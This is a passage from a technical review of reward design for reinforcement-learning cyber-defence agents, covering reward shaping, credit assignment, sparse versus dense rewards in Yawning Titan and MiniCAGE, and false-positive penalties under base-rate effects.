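If the designer sets the potential at the end of the episode to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot change the starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and does not change which policy is best. Setting the final potential to zero matters in a gym that stops after 100 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the final potential would otherwise count at 37% of its size, and the agent could gain by making the network look good in the last step.

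A good potential moves the signal to the step where it is needed. If $\Phi$ fell by about 4.7 when the attacker gained its foothold at step 5, the agent would receive the penalty for the expected damage immediately instead of 75 steps later. The ideal potential is the return the best policy would achieve from each state, but a designer who already knew those returns would have little need to train an agent.

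Hidden state makes even a rough potential hard to define. A simulator can compute $\Phi$ from the true state during training, but on a real network the defender cannot be sure that a quiet machine is clean. If the potential is based on current alerts, the shaping rewards still cancel over the episode, so the agent cannot exploit them for extra reward. But they guide the agent poorly, because a missed intrusion leaves the potential unchanged and a false alert subtracts reward that the agent gets back when the alert clears. A potential based on the agent's belief about the state would be better in principle, because it would fall as evidence of an intrusion built up. Computing it, however, requires a model of how attackers behave and how often detectors miss them.

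### Turning a language model's advice into a bonus

A designer can also ask a language model which actions deserve an early reward. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) tried this in CAGE 2 and its predecessor, CAGE 1, which has the same number of hosts but only 54 actions.

During training, their system records each step in which another machine is compromised. After a warm-up, it sends Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a request every ten batches with up to 20 of these cases, at most three per machine. Each case lists the compromised and clean machines, the action PPO chose, and whether the reward then rose or fell. For each machine, the model recommends an action such as analysing, removing or restoring. A 300,000-step run makes at most 13 of these requests.

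The advice never overrides the agent. After each batch, the system goes back to the steps with a new compromise and checks whether the agent's action matched the current advice for that machine. If so, it adds

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + 0.01\,w$$

before PPO calculates the advantages. The weight $w$ is 1 for the recommended action and between 0.15 and 0.5 for related ones. The finished agent runs without the language model.

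This is an ordinary bonus, not a potential-based one, and Martinez and colleagues do not claim that it preserves the best policy. Its small size limits how much it can distort the policy. On the gym's scale, 0.01 is a tenth of the penalty for one compromised office computer for one step, so an agent that let an attacker in to collect the bonus for a restore would lose more reward than it gained.

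They compared the method with plain PPO and with three strengths of potential-based shaping. The potential in those comparisons came from the alerts visible to the defender, weighted by how severe each compromise was and how much the machine mattered. These are the average scores after 300,000 steps:

| Gym and attacker | *Ask the Expert* | Plain PPO | Best potential-based version |
|---|---|---|---|
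| CAGE 1, B-line | −22.3 | −25.9 | −34.4 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −9.7 | −27.7 | −18.0 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

The advantage was larger earlier in training. After 100,000 steps in CAGE 2, *Ask the Expert* scored −61.3 against B-line, compared with −89.7 for plain PPO, and −98.8 against Meander, compared with −139.9. The main benefit in CAGE 2 is therefore faster learning. The final gap of 1.8 points against Meander is small for tests of 20 episodes each. Potential-based shaping finished behind plain PPO in three of the four settings. This is compatible with the theory, because the proof shows only that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, not that PPO will find it sooner.

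The system adds the bonus only to the training data, so the evaluation score does not include it. That score is the gym's reward, which also served as the training signal. Martinez and colleagues do not report a separate measure, such as the number of machines lost, so any flaw in the CAGE 2 penalties carries over into the comparison.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the language model. When the model's latest answer does not mention a newly compromised machine, the system gives full weight to restoring it. A fixed rule that rewards restoring any newly compromised machine might do nearly as well, but Martinez and colleagues did not test one. The system's list of compromised machines comes from a breakdown of the reward. Martinez and colleagues describe this breakdown as visible to the defender, but CAGE 2 computes its reward from the network's true state, so a team training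 on real alerts would not have such a list.

### Moving the penalty back to the mistake

Return redistribution keeps the total reward of an episode but changes when the agent receives it. In the best-known version, *RUDDER* (2018), a neural network with memory reads the episode step by step and predicts the final return. Each step's new reward is the change in that prediction:

$$\tilde r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

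where $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$. Suppose the network predicts a return of −2 before step 5 and −6 after the agent ignores the alert. Step 5 then receives −4. By step 80 the network already expects the attack to succeed, so the disruption itself adds little.

On an artificial task with a reward delay of 10 steps, *RUDDER* needed about 3,500 episodes on average to learn, compared with 10,900 for a method that learns from complete returns and 66,100 for Q-learning, which passes value back one step at a time. With a delay of 35 steps, it needed about 3,900, while the other two needed 50,500 and 383,400.

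Nobody appears to have tested return redistribution in a cyber gym, and hidden intrusions would weaken it. If the attacker enters silently at step 5 and the first alert comes at step 60, a prediction network that receives only alerts gets no evidence of the intrusion until step 60. Its prediction would change only then, so that step would receive most of the penalty. In a simulator, the network could take the true state as input during training, which would put the penalty closer to the actual mistake, although the defender still couldn't observe what it had done wrong.

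### Several defenders, one score

CAGE 4 also makes it hard to tell which agent was responsible, because its five blue agents guard separate zones but share one team reward. If one agent overlooks a foothold and the attacker uses it to reach a server in another agent's zone, all five receive the same penalty. The simulator has a function that should break the reward down by machine, but Rice and colleagues found that it fails with an error.

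Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, who organised CAGE 4, built it because single agents scale poorly to large networks (*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, 2025). Learned teams have not clearly won in CAGE 4. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a team in which each agent learns its own policy for its own subnet. The team came fifth, the highest place for an entry that did not rely on hand-written rules.

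A common alternative is a central critic that takes the state of the whole network as input during training, while each agent acts on its own observations. *L2M-AID* (2025) uses this design for industrial systems and presents it as an effective answer to credit assignment. The critic helps with hidden state because it can predict that a foothold in one zone threatens another. But if it predicts only the team's return and the agents share one reward, every agent gets the same advantage, including the four that had nothing to do with the mistake.

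QMIX goes further by learning a separate value for each agent's action and combining these into a value for the team. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025) compares it with DIAL, in which agents learn to send each other messages. In a simple game where defenders detected 95% of attacks, QMIX scored slightly better, at −4.2 against −4.9. In a more complex game with 50% detection, DIAL scored much better, at −3.6 against −7.8 on a small network and −26.4 against −43.4 on a large one. Sharing information helped more than dividing up the credit in this harder game, perhaps because an agent cannot learn from a penalty whose cause it cannot see.

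### One score for a whole investigation

Language-model agents face the same problem in a starker form. An investigation may take dozens of turns, each with a passage of reasoning and a tool call, and end in a single score. A critic for a large model is expensive and hard to train, so many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without one. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores:

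$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose a model investigates the same phishing incident four times. Two runs succeed and score 1, and two fail and score 0. GRPO gives every turn in the successful runs an advantage of +1 and every turn in the failed runs an advantage of −1. If a failed run consisted of eleven sensible log searches and one isolation of the wrong server, all twelve actions become less probable. If all four runs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

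*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) defines decision density, $\rho$, as the share of turns that affect the outcome. The effects of the other, routine turns cancel out on average, but they add noise to any one batch. With an accurate critic, scoring each turn separately improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. If only 2 of 50 turns matter, $\rho = 0.04$, and the improvement is five times what it would be if every turn mattered. Results from an artificial environment with adjustable density matched this prediction almost perfectly.

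Security investigations probably have a low decision density, since most log searches are routine. This favours turn-level credit. But Pernot and Retault also show that the benefit shrinks as the critic's errors grow, and the critic makes large errors when intruders are hidden.

Several recent methods therefore try to separate good turns from bad ones. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) argues for rewarding individual turns. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) compares each step with similar ones without training a critic, *Self-Credit* (2026) rescales credit within each group of runs, and *ProAS* (2026) adjusts credit according to progress on the task. These are general methods for language-model agents, and none appears to have been tested on cyber defence.

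*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives a simple proof that hidden state limits all such methods. Suppose the logs from a set of incidents look identical. The agent isolates the machine in half of the incidents, and all of them end well. Isolation may have been necessary in those cases and would have been harmless in the rest, or it may never have been necessary and would have caused an outage in the rest. The logs fit both explanations, so they cannot show whether isolating deserves credit or blame. Zhang's solution is to return to the exact state before the action, including everything hidden, and try the alternative. This is possible in a simulator that saves its full state, but not in a live intrusion.

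There are few tests on security tasks. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated incidents of up to 15 steps. The training method compared runs separately on four parts of the reward, including correct containment and efficiency, before combining the results, so it separated credit by goal but not by turn. The trained model took at least one wrong containment action in 70% of episodes, compared with 45% for Anthropic's untuned Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barnes describes the experiment as preliminary.

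Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, used GRPO to train a model of similar size that decides whether to close an alert as harmless. For attack types it had not seen in training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts before GRPO and 43–86% afterwards, across six runs. The model gives one verdict per alert, so the failure cannot come from spreading credit over many turns, and better credit assignment would not have fixed it.

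*I2C-GRPO* (Zloof, Shuster and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of turn-level credit. It cut recorded investigations off just before each decision, which gave 1,536 starting points. From each, a 4-billion-parameter model proposed eight possible next steps, and a second model scored them by how well they targeted important findings, without carrying them out. GRPO then compared the eight proposals, so a later mistake did not reduce the credit for a good step.

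The trained model then ran full investigations of new alerts. On one set of denial-of-service attacks, it had an F1 score of 0.869, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. The same model scored 0.236 without training, and 0.308 when Zloof and colleagues removed the reward for important findings but kept the smaller rewards for correct format and for asking questions. On infiltration attacks, the trained model scored 0.731 and missed about a third of the attacks.

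The model clearly learned something useful from the per-turn reward, but that reward ignores whether the final verdict is right. It also credits a question for what the agent is trying to find out, not for what the answer reveals or how the agent later uses it. Zloof and colleagues did not train a comparison model on final verdicts alone, so their results cannot show how much of the gain came from assigning credit turn by turn.

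## Frequent or rare rewards: what the experiments show

Most remedies for late penalties give the agent more feedback. Elizabeth Bates, Chris Hicks and Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute instead cut the reward down to one or two terms. Their experiments compare dense rewards, which score most steps by adding up penalties and bonuses, with sparse rewards, which are zero except in a few states tied directly to the goal.

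Designers usually choose dense rewards because an agent that starts by acting at random may never come across a rare one. But each extra reward term needs a weight relative to the others, which somebody has to guess.

In 2025, *Less is more?* compared three rewards in Yawning Titan. In 2026, Bates and colleagues extended the experiment to five rewards and added a third turn order, a second algorithm and a second gym. The 2025 scores reappear in the 2026 tables with the sign reversed, so the later study apparently builds on the same training runs and does not independently confirm the 2025 results.

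### The five rewards

| Reward | Yawning Titan, each step | MiniCAGE, each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no host is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | Not tested |
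| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised node, plus costs for actions | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

In MiniCAGE, the condition "no host is compromised" must exclude User0, where the attacker has a permanent foothold. Otherwise no agent could earn the reward.

For each Yawning Titan setting, Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents from scratch and tested each one over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Training ranged from 0.5 million steps for 2-node networks to 2.5 million for 50-node networks. Only some agents could place decoys. The main experiments used PPO with a standard library's default settings, and others used DQN. The project took about 1,478 processor-days.

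Twenty-five runs are worthwhile because one run is weak evidence about a training method. When Rice and colleagues retrained the CAGE 4 defender KEEP with three random seeds, the average scores ranged from −316.72 to −189.97.

### Counting compromised nodes directly

Training rewards on different scales cannot show which agent defends better. Bates and colleagues therefore read the number of compromised nodes straight from the simulator. Their ground truth score for step $t$ is

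$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\big(m_t^{\text{intra}},\ m_t^{\text{end}}\big)$$

where $m_t^{\text{intra}}$ is the number of compromised nodes within the step and $m_t^{\text{end}}$ is the number at its end. Lower is better. In the earlier example of a third node lost and restored within one step, the counts are 3 and 2. The score is therefore 3, while a reward based on the end of the step registers only 2.

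The score counts every compromised node equally and does not account for the actions the defender took to limit compromise. It suits the sparse positive and dense negative rewards, which also concern only compromise, but suits the complex dense negative reward less well because that reward also trains agents to use restores sparingly.

An average can hide rare disasters, so the study also reports how each agent does in its worst 5% of episodes. The measure is conditional value at risk, a tool from finance that Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted for trained agents. For a score $X$ where high numbers are bad, it is

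$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid X \ge q_{0.95}(X)\big]$$

where $q_{0.95}$ is the value that 95% of episodes stay below. With 1,000 test episodes, this is the average of the worst 50.

### Results in Yawning Titan

These are the averages over all network sizes and turn orders for agents that could place decoys:

| Reward | PPO average | PPO worst 5% | DQN average | DQN worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.12 | 1.50 |
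| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.48 | 2.38 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 | 5.44 | 5.91 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | 3.80 | 4.22 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 5.98 | 7.16 |

With PPO, agents trained on either reward for a clean network lost fewer than half as many nodes as agents trained on the dense rewards. The gap widens as networks grow. In 2-node networks, agents trained on the sparse positive-negative and dense negative rewards scored almost the same (0.92 and 0.98). In 20-node networks they scored 0.69 and 8.19, and in 50-node networks 6.58 and 17.78.

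One entry in the paper's breakdown by network size must be wrong, because it gives the complex dense negative reward an average of 8.73 compromised nodes in a 5-node network. An error in that entry would explain why the breakdowns by size and by turn order both average 7.63 for this reward instead of 6.21. The overall ranking does not depend on this entry.

The worst 5% of PPO episodes were only slightly worse than the average. The attacker follows a fixed strategy, except that it sometimes does nothing, so a given agent's episodes are much alike. Most of the risk in Yawning Titan is that training will produce a bad agent.

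Bates and colleagues also report that training was much steadier with sparse rewards. By their measure of fluctuation, the PPO training curves were more than twenty times as unstable with dense rewards. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the measure uses each agent's own training reward, which often runs to hundreds of points per episode for dense rewards but cannot exceed 100 for the sparse positive reward. Chan and colleagues recommend dividing such measures by the range of performance, but the 2026 paper does not describe doing so here. The sparse negative reward also produced very steady curves, but its agents performed worst.

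### Who moves first

In a simulator that works in steps, one side's action has to take effect first. Bates and colleagues tried attacker first, defender first, and an order they call random. In the random order, the side that goes first in the episode is picked at random, and the two sides then swap places after every step. The attacker therefore moves twice in a row once every two steps.

The table again shows results for the PPO agents with decoys, averaged over all network sizes. It leaves out the complex dense negative reward because of the faulty entry.

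| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 |
| Dense negative | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 |
| Sparse negative | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 |

When the attacker moves first, the best possible score is 0.90, because the attacker strikes on 90% of steps, always succeeds, and takes the entry node before the defender can act. The defender's best response is to restore the node within the same step. The sparse positive agents did this and earned the maximum training return of 100. Their return was the same as if they had never lost a node, even though the attacker broke into one on 90% of steps.

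When the defender moves first, a decoy can stop the attack before it succeeds, so a score of 0 is possible. In the 50-node network, 23 of the 25 sparse positive agents scored 0, and none of the dense negative agents did.

Agents struggled with the random order under every reward. In the 50-node network, the sparse positive-negative agents averaged 18.04 compromised nodes and the dense negative agents 32.39. The gap would be wider for a team that trained 25 agents with each reward and kept the best one, because the best sparse run had 0.94 compromised nodes and the best dense run had 27.67, more than half the network.

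The sparse positive reward has a clear weak spot when the defender moves first and has no decoys. The attacker then has the last word in every step, so the network can end a step clean only if the attacker does nothing, which happens 10% of the time. *Less is more?* shows the effect by network size, here with the minus signs removed:

| Nodes | Sparse positive | Dense negative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
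| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

With 10 or more nodes, the dense reward is clearly better. The sparse positive-negative reward, which the 2025 study did not test, largely avoids the problem and averages 1.11 across the five sizes, probably because the penalty for total loss gives a struggling agent something to learn from while clean steps are still rare.

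In Bates and colleagues' DQN experiments in Yawning Titan, the dense negative reward beat both sparse rewards for a clean network when the defender moved first. It scored 0.77, where lower is better, compared with 1.25 for sparse positive-negative and 2.12 for sparse positive. This contradicts their claim that one of the two sparse rewards produced the best agents in every configuration, with both DQN and PPO.

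### A restore on every step

With the attacker moving first, the sparse positive agents got their perfect score of 0.90 by restoring a node on all 100 steps, even when the attacker did nothing, which is a strange way to run a network. The dense agents restored nodes only a little less often, on 88 steps with the dense negative reward and 81 with the complex one, which deducts half a point for each restore.

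Yawning Titan has no users in these experiments, so nobody loses work when a machine goes down. In a real office, the machine at the entry point would be unusable all day. Under CAGE 2's scoring, 100 restores would carry the same total penalty as ten successful attacks on the operational server.

Hicks and colleagues warn about this kind of result, noting that without simulated users, an agent may learn to defend the network in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026), a newer simulator, reports service uptime alongside the number of compromised hosts, which reveals when an agent protects the network by making it unusable. The Yawning Titan results don't include uptime, so they show which reward best teaches an agent to remove intruders when removal carries no penalty.

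### Why a penalty for total failure fades

The sparse negative reward did worst by a wide margin, although it is as simple as the sparse positive one and also describes something any defender would care about. It did poorly because the agent stops receiving it long before learning to defend well.

Suppose an agent in the 50-node network has no effect on the attacker. The attacker takes 0.9 nodes per step on average and holds all 50 after about 56 steps, so the agent receives roughly 45 penalties by the end of the episode. Suppose the agent then learns to slow the attacker down, so that the attacker holds 49 nodes after 100 steps. The return is now 0, the same as for a perfect defence, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to save those 49 nodes.

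Even before that point, the signal becomes rare. If no episode in a batch contains a penalty and the critic has learned to expect none, every advantage is close to zero and the policy barely changes. With a 1% chance of total failure per episode, a batch of 100 episodes contains one failure on average. At 0.1%, the chance that a batch contains none is

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

so nine batches in ten teach the agent nothing about the danger.

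This happens early enough to show in the training returns. When decoys were available and the attacker moved first, agents trained with the sparse negative reward earned an average return of 0.0, the highest possible, while 9.3 nodes were compromised in a typical step.

Researchers have known about a milder form of this problem for years. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) that agents which learn to avoid a catastrophe tend to forget about it and periodically run into it again. In *Trial without Error* (2017), agents penalized for catastrophes caused fewer of them, but the rate settled at a low level above zero.

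A reward for a clean network is rare in the sense that few states earn it. Fifty nodes that are each clean or compromised can form about $10^{15}$ combinations, and only one of them is entirely clean. But every episode starts in that state, and the attacker does nothing in the first step 10% of the time, so even a useless agent earns the reward in at least one episode in ten. As the agent improves, it keeps the network clean for more steps and earns the reward more often. If any node is still compromised at the end of a step, the agent immediately loses a point.

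"Sparse" therefore describes the share of states that earn a reward, not how often a competent agent receives one. An agent that performs perfectly under the sparse positive reward gets +1 on every step.

### Sign, constant shifts and scale

The two most successful rewards are also the only ones with a positive number for a clean network, so perhaps agents simply learn better from positive numbers. Bates and colleagues tested this in 10-node networks. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, which gave 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. They also turned the dense negative reward into a dense positive one, with +1 for every clean node. These are the scores with decoys:

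| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive (+1 or 0) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Sparse positive minus 1 (0 or −1) | 0.90 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Dense negative | 1.82 | 1.48 | 6.33 |
| Dense positive | 1.64 | 1.15 | 6.80 |

Changing the sign made little difference. The experiment also casts doubt on rarity as the explanation. The shifted reward works almost as well as the original, even though it gives a poor agent −1 on nearly every step and so is hardly sparse in the usual sense. Both versions depend only on whether the network is clean.

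A second test shifted the sparse positive reward by five different constants. The agent received $1-c$ for a clean network and $-c$ otherwise, with $c$ between −0.5 and 1.5. All episodes have the same length, so the shift changes every policy's return equally and should not matter. At first it mattered a great deal. Bates and colleagues traced this to the way their PPO software limits each update. The actor and the critic share one limit, and the shift moves the value that the critic has to learn for a hopeless state to

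$$V = -\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is −100. The critic's large errors then use up most of the shared limit, so the actor hardly changes.

They gave the actor and critic separate networks and limits, and tuned some other settings. After that, nearly every shift gave the best possible score of 0.90 when agents had no decoys and the order was fixed. Scores in the hardest case, random order with decoys, still varied between 2.02 and 4.98.

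This finding has an awkward consequence for the main comparison. In a fully compromised 50-node network, the dense negative reward is −50 per step, so the critic has to learn a value of about

$$-\frac{50}{1-0.99} = -5{,}000$$

whereas values under the sparse positive reward never exceed 100. If a shift of 1 can cripple PPO, penalties of up to 50 could do much more harm. The main experiments used the original software with the shared limit. None of the ablations divides the dense reward by the number of nodes or retrains it with separate limits.

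The 2026 study's claim that dense rewards are liable to bias agents towards worse solutions does not explain the results well for the dense negative reward when the attacker moves first. Restoring the entry node after every attack leaves no compromised nodes at the end of the step, so it earns the maximum under both the dense negative and the sparse positive reward. Even the complex dense negative reward favours this policy, because it deducts 0.5 for a restore and 1 per step for each compromised node. Yet in the 50-node network with decoys, all 25 sparse positive agents found the policy and none of the 50 dense agents did. PPO failed to learn it from the dense rewards even though they favoured it.

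Scale is probably not the whole explanation. DQN has no actor that could share a limit with a critic, and the dense rewards still did worse with it on average. Tuning PPO also improved the sparse positive reward's results where they had been weak, in the 10-node network without decoys and with the defender first. There, 25 of 25 agents reached the best score, up from 10. Training settings can evidently matter as much as the choice between a sparse and a dense reward, and the dense rewards did not get the same tuning.

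### MiniCAGE

MiniCAGE is a harder test because its hosts differ in importance and the attacker has a definite target. Bates and colleagues trained agents in MiniCAGE for 2.5 million steps against the B-line attacker. The table gives the PPO results. The last row is the average CAGE 2 reward per step, converted into a score for 100 steps.

| Measure | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
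|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised hosts, average | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.77 | 1.41 |
| Compromised hosts, worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 | 0.03 |
| Privileged intrusions, operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 11.55 | 8.12 |
| Privileged intrusions, enterprise servers | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 21.80 |
| Privileged intrusions, office computers | 20.64 | 22.16 | 1.07 | 4.20 |
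| Restores per episode | 66.33 | 75.18 | 28.60 | 85.58 |
| CAGE 2 score | −137 | −101 | −225 | −99 |

The sparse positive reward has the best average, but not by much. The 95% confidence intervals, 1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51, overlap slightly. DQN gave a similar result, with 1.48 for the sparse positive reward and 1.57 for the standard one. The advantage of sparse rewards grows with the size of the environment, but it shrinks from 57% fewer compromised nodes in Yawning Titan, compared with the complex dense negative reward, to 9% fewer in the more realistic MiniCAGE. The drop in MiniCAGE conflicts with a plain-language summary in which Bates and colleagues write that the advantage grows with "the size and realism of the environment".

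The claim of lower risk does not hold in MiniCAGE either. In its worst 5% of episodes, the sparse positive agent lost 3.11 hosts, compared with 2.02 for the agent trained on the standard reward. It also let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often.

The sparse agent did better at protecting servers. The attacker gained privileged access to a server only 1.64 times per episode, compared with 29.92 times under the standard reward. The sparse agent mostly restores office computers and keeps the attacker in the user subnet, while the standard agent spends 57 of its 86 restores on enterprise servers, where the attacker keeps coming back. This difference follows from the relative weights in the CAGE 2 formula, which give an agent little reason to restore office computers for their own sake.

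Which agent is better depends on what the organisation most wants to avoid. A factory that must avoid stoppages would prefer the agent with 0.03 disruptions to the one with 0.28. A company with confidential files on its servers would be alarmed by 30 privileged intrusions, even short ones. Bates and colleagues consider it untenable in practice to sacrifice the enterprise servers to keep the attacker just short of its target.

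A low intrusion count can mean that the agent prevented intrusions well or that the attacker stayed for a long time undisturbed. The counts appear to record how often the attacker gained privileges, not how long it kept them. The sparse negative agent had only about one such intrusion per episode on office computers but by far the most compromised hosts, presumably because it rarely removed the attacker, which then had no need to break in again.

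The sparse positive agent's median score in CAGE 2 is about −97, but its average is −137. Bates and colleagues attribute the poor average to disruptions of the operational server. At 10 points each, however, 0.28 disruptions per episode account for only 2.8 of the 40 points between the median and the average. The attacker may be holding servers for a long time in the bad episodes. Otherwise, the scores and the disruption rate do not match.

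A larger problem is that the sparse rewards narrowly beat a weak example of dense training. In the 2023 experiments by Bates and colleagues, agents trained on the same CAGE 2 reward scored −15.99 over 100 steps against B-line. The agent trained on that reward in 2026 scored about −99, roughly six times worse. The gap does not show that anything went wrong in 2026, because the 2023 agents trained for about three times as many episodes, used the competition winner's settings and had a built-in rule for choosing decoys.

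The same comparison weakens the finding that agents trained on sparse rewards use restores sparingly. The sparse positive agent made 66 restores per episode, fewer than 86 but still two steps in three. The 2023 agents cannot have averaged more than 16, because each restore costs a point and they lost only 16 points in total. A well-trained agent can evidently learn to limit its restores from an explicit penalty.

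### Where frequent rewards still help

Bates and colleagues recommend sparse, goal-aligned rewards as the default for cyber defence, provided that agents encounter them often enough during training. They do not claim that sparse rewards are always better. Both of their gyms use scripted attackers and start every episode with a clean or nearly clean network, which they acknowledge is part of why sparse rewards work well.

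An agent that starts far from its goal has a much harder time. Suppose that a reward requires three particular actions in a row and the agent can choose from 145, as in CAGE 2. Random attempts succeed about once in

$$145^3 \approx 3 \text{ million}$$

tries. Attackers usually face this kind of problem, because they begin outside the machine they want. For example, the penetration-testing agent in *Mind the Gap* (2024) receives 1,000 points for compromising a machine, but also 100 for useful information about it and −10 for a wrong or illogical action.

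*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tested agents on MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the ordinary valley, agents reliably found the exit even when only the exit earned a reward. In an extended valley, the greater distance made finding the exit the bottleneck. A penalty of 1 on every step solved this because every move then gave the agent feedback.

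Theory also supports extra rewards. Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022) proved in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that certain shaped rewards reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. However, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that shaping rewards that an agent learns for itself can fail when the original reward is extremely rare, and adds an exploration bonus to help the agent find that reward.

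A defender that takes over a network halfway through an intrusion can be in the same position as these agents, because it may need many correct restores before it sees a single clean step. It also has to know when the network is clean. In Yawning Titan, the observation includes each node's compromise status, and when the attacker moved first, the sparse positive agents never used their scan action. Bates and colleagues make their recommendation only for cases where the clean state can be identified, which is the hardest part of the job when the defender has only alerts.

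## Penalties for false positives

A defender that relies only on alerts will sometimes act against a machine that was never compromised. Isolating a healthy mail server stops the mail just as an attack would, so many designers penalise these false positives. The larger the penalty, the surer the agent must be before it acts.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that correct containment gains $g$ points, false containment costs $c$, and doing nothing scores 0. If the agent's belief that a machine is compromised is $p$, containing it brings on average

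$$p\,g - (1-p)\,c$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

With $g = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, containment raises the expected reward when the probability of an attack exceeds one third. Raising $c$ to 5 moves that threshold to 0.83.

A penalty $m$ for leaving a real attack alone changes the comparison, because doing nothing now costs $p\,m$ on average. The threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{c}{c+g+m}$$

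With $c = 5$ and $g = 1$, a penalty of 9 for a missed attack lowers the threshold from 0.83 to one third. The effect of a false-positive penalty therefore depends on the reward for a correct response and the penalty for a missed attack.

### When attacks are rare

The belief $p$ depends on how common attacks are, and people tend to forget this. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated the mistake with a medical test, but the sum is the same for an intrusion detector. Suppose that one event in 10,000 is malicious, and that the detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. When it fires, the probability of an attack is

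$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0098$$

or about 1%. An agent that contains a machine on every such alert loses 0.49 points per action with $c = 0.5$ and $g = 1$. Acting would pay only if a correct containment gained about 101 times what a false one cost.

Better evidence also helps. With the same detection rate, an alert would justify containment at $c = 0.5$ if the false-alarm rate were below about 1 in 5,000. At $c = 5$, it would have to be below about 1 in 50,000. A second alert from an independent detector of the original quality raises the probability from 1% to about 50%, which is enough for the lower penalty but not the higher one. (Real detectors often react to the same harmless event, so a second alert is usually worth less than this.)

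Axelsson's intrusion example is a small site with a few dozen users, 100,000 events a day and two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of its alarms are real. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the problem persisted and that researchers still lacked a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

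Cyber gyms hide the problem because attacks are far more common in them than on real networks. In CAGE 2, the attacker has a foothold in every episode. An agent trained in a gym where half of all alerts are genuine, with $c = 0.5$ and $g = 1$, learns to act on every alert because 50% is above the one-third threshold for acting. On a network where one alert in 100 is genuine, the same policy is wrong 99 times out of 100.

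In theory, the designer can correct for this by multiplying the training penalty by the ratio of the odds in the two settings:

$$c_{\text{train}} = c \times \frac{\text{odds of an attack in training}}{\text{odds of an attack in use}}$$

Here that gives $0.5 \times 99 = 49.5$. The correction assumes that attacks look the same in both places, and that harmless events do too. It also requires knowing how often the real network is attacked.

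### Charging for the action or for the mistake

CAGE 2 applies the same restore penalty whether or not the host was compromised. A flat penalty $k$ still discourages false positives, because a needless restore incurs the penalty and gains nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the host is compromised and $g$ is the gain from containing a real compromise, containment increases expected reward when $p\,g > k$, so the threshold for $p$ is $k/g$.

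Restoring a compromised CAGE 2 server gains the agent 1 point for every step of compromise it prevents. If a restore would prevent ten steps, the agent should restore the server when the chance of compromise is above 10%.

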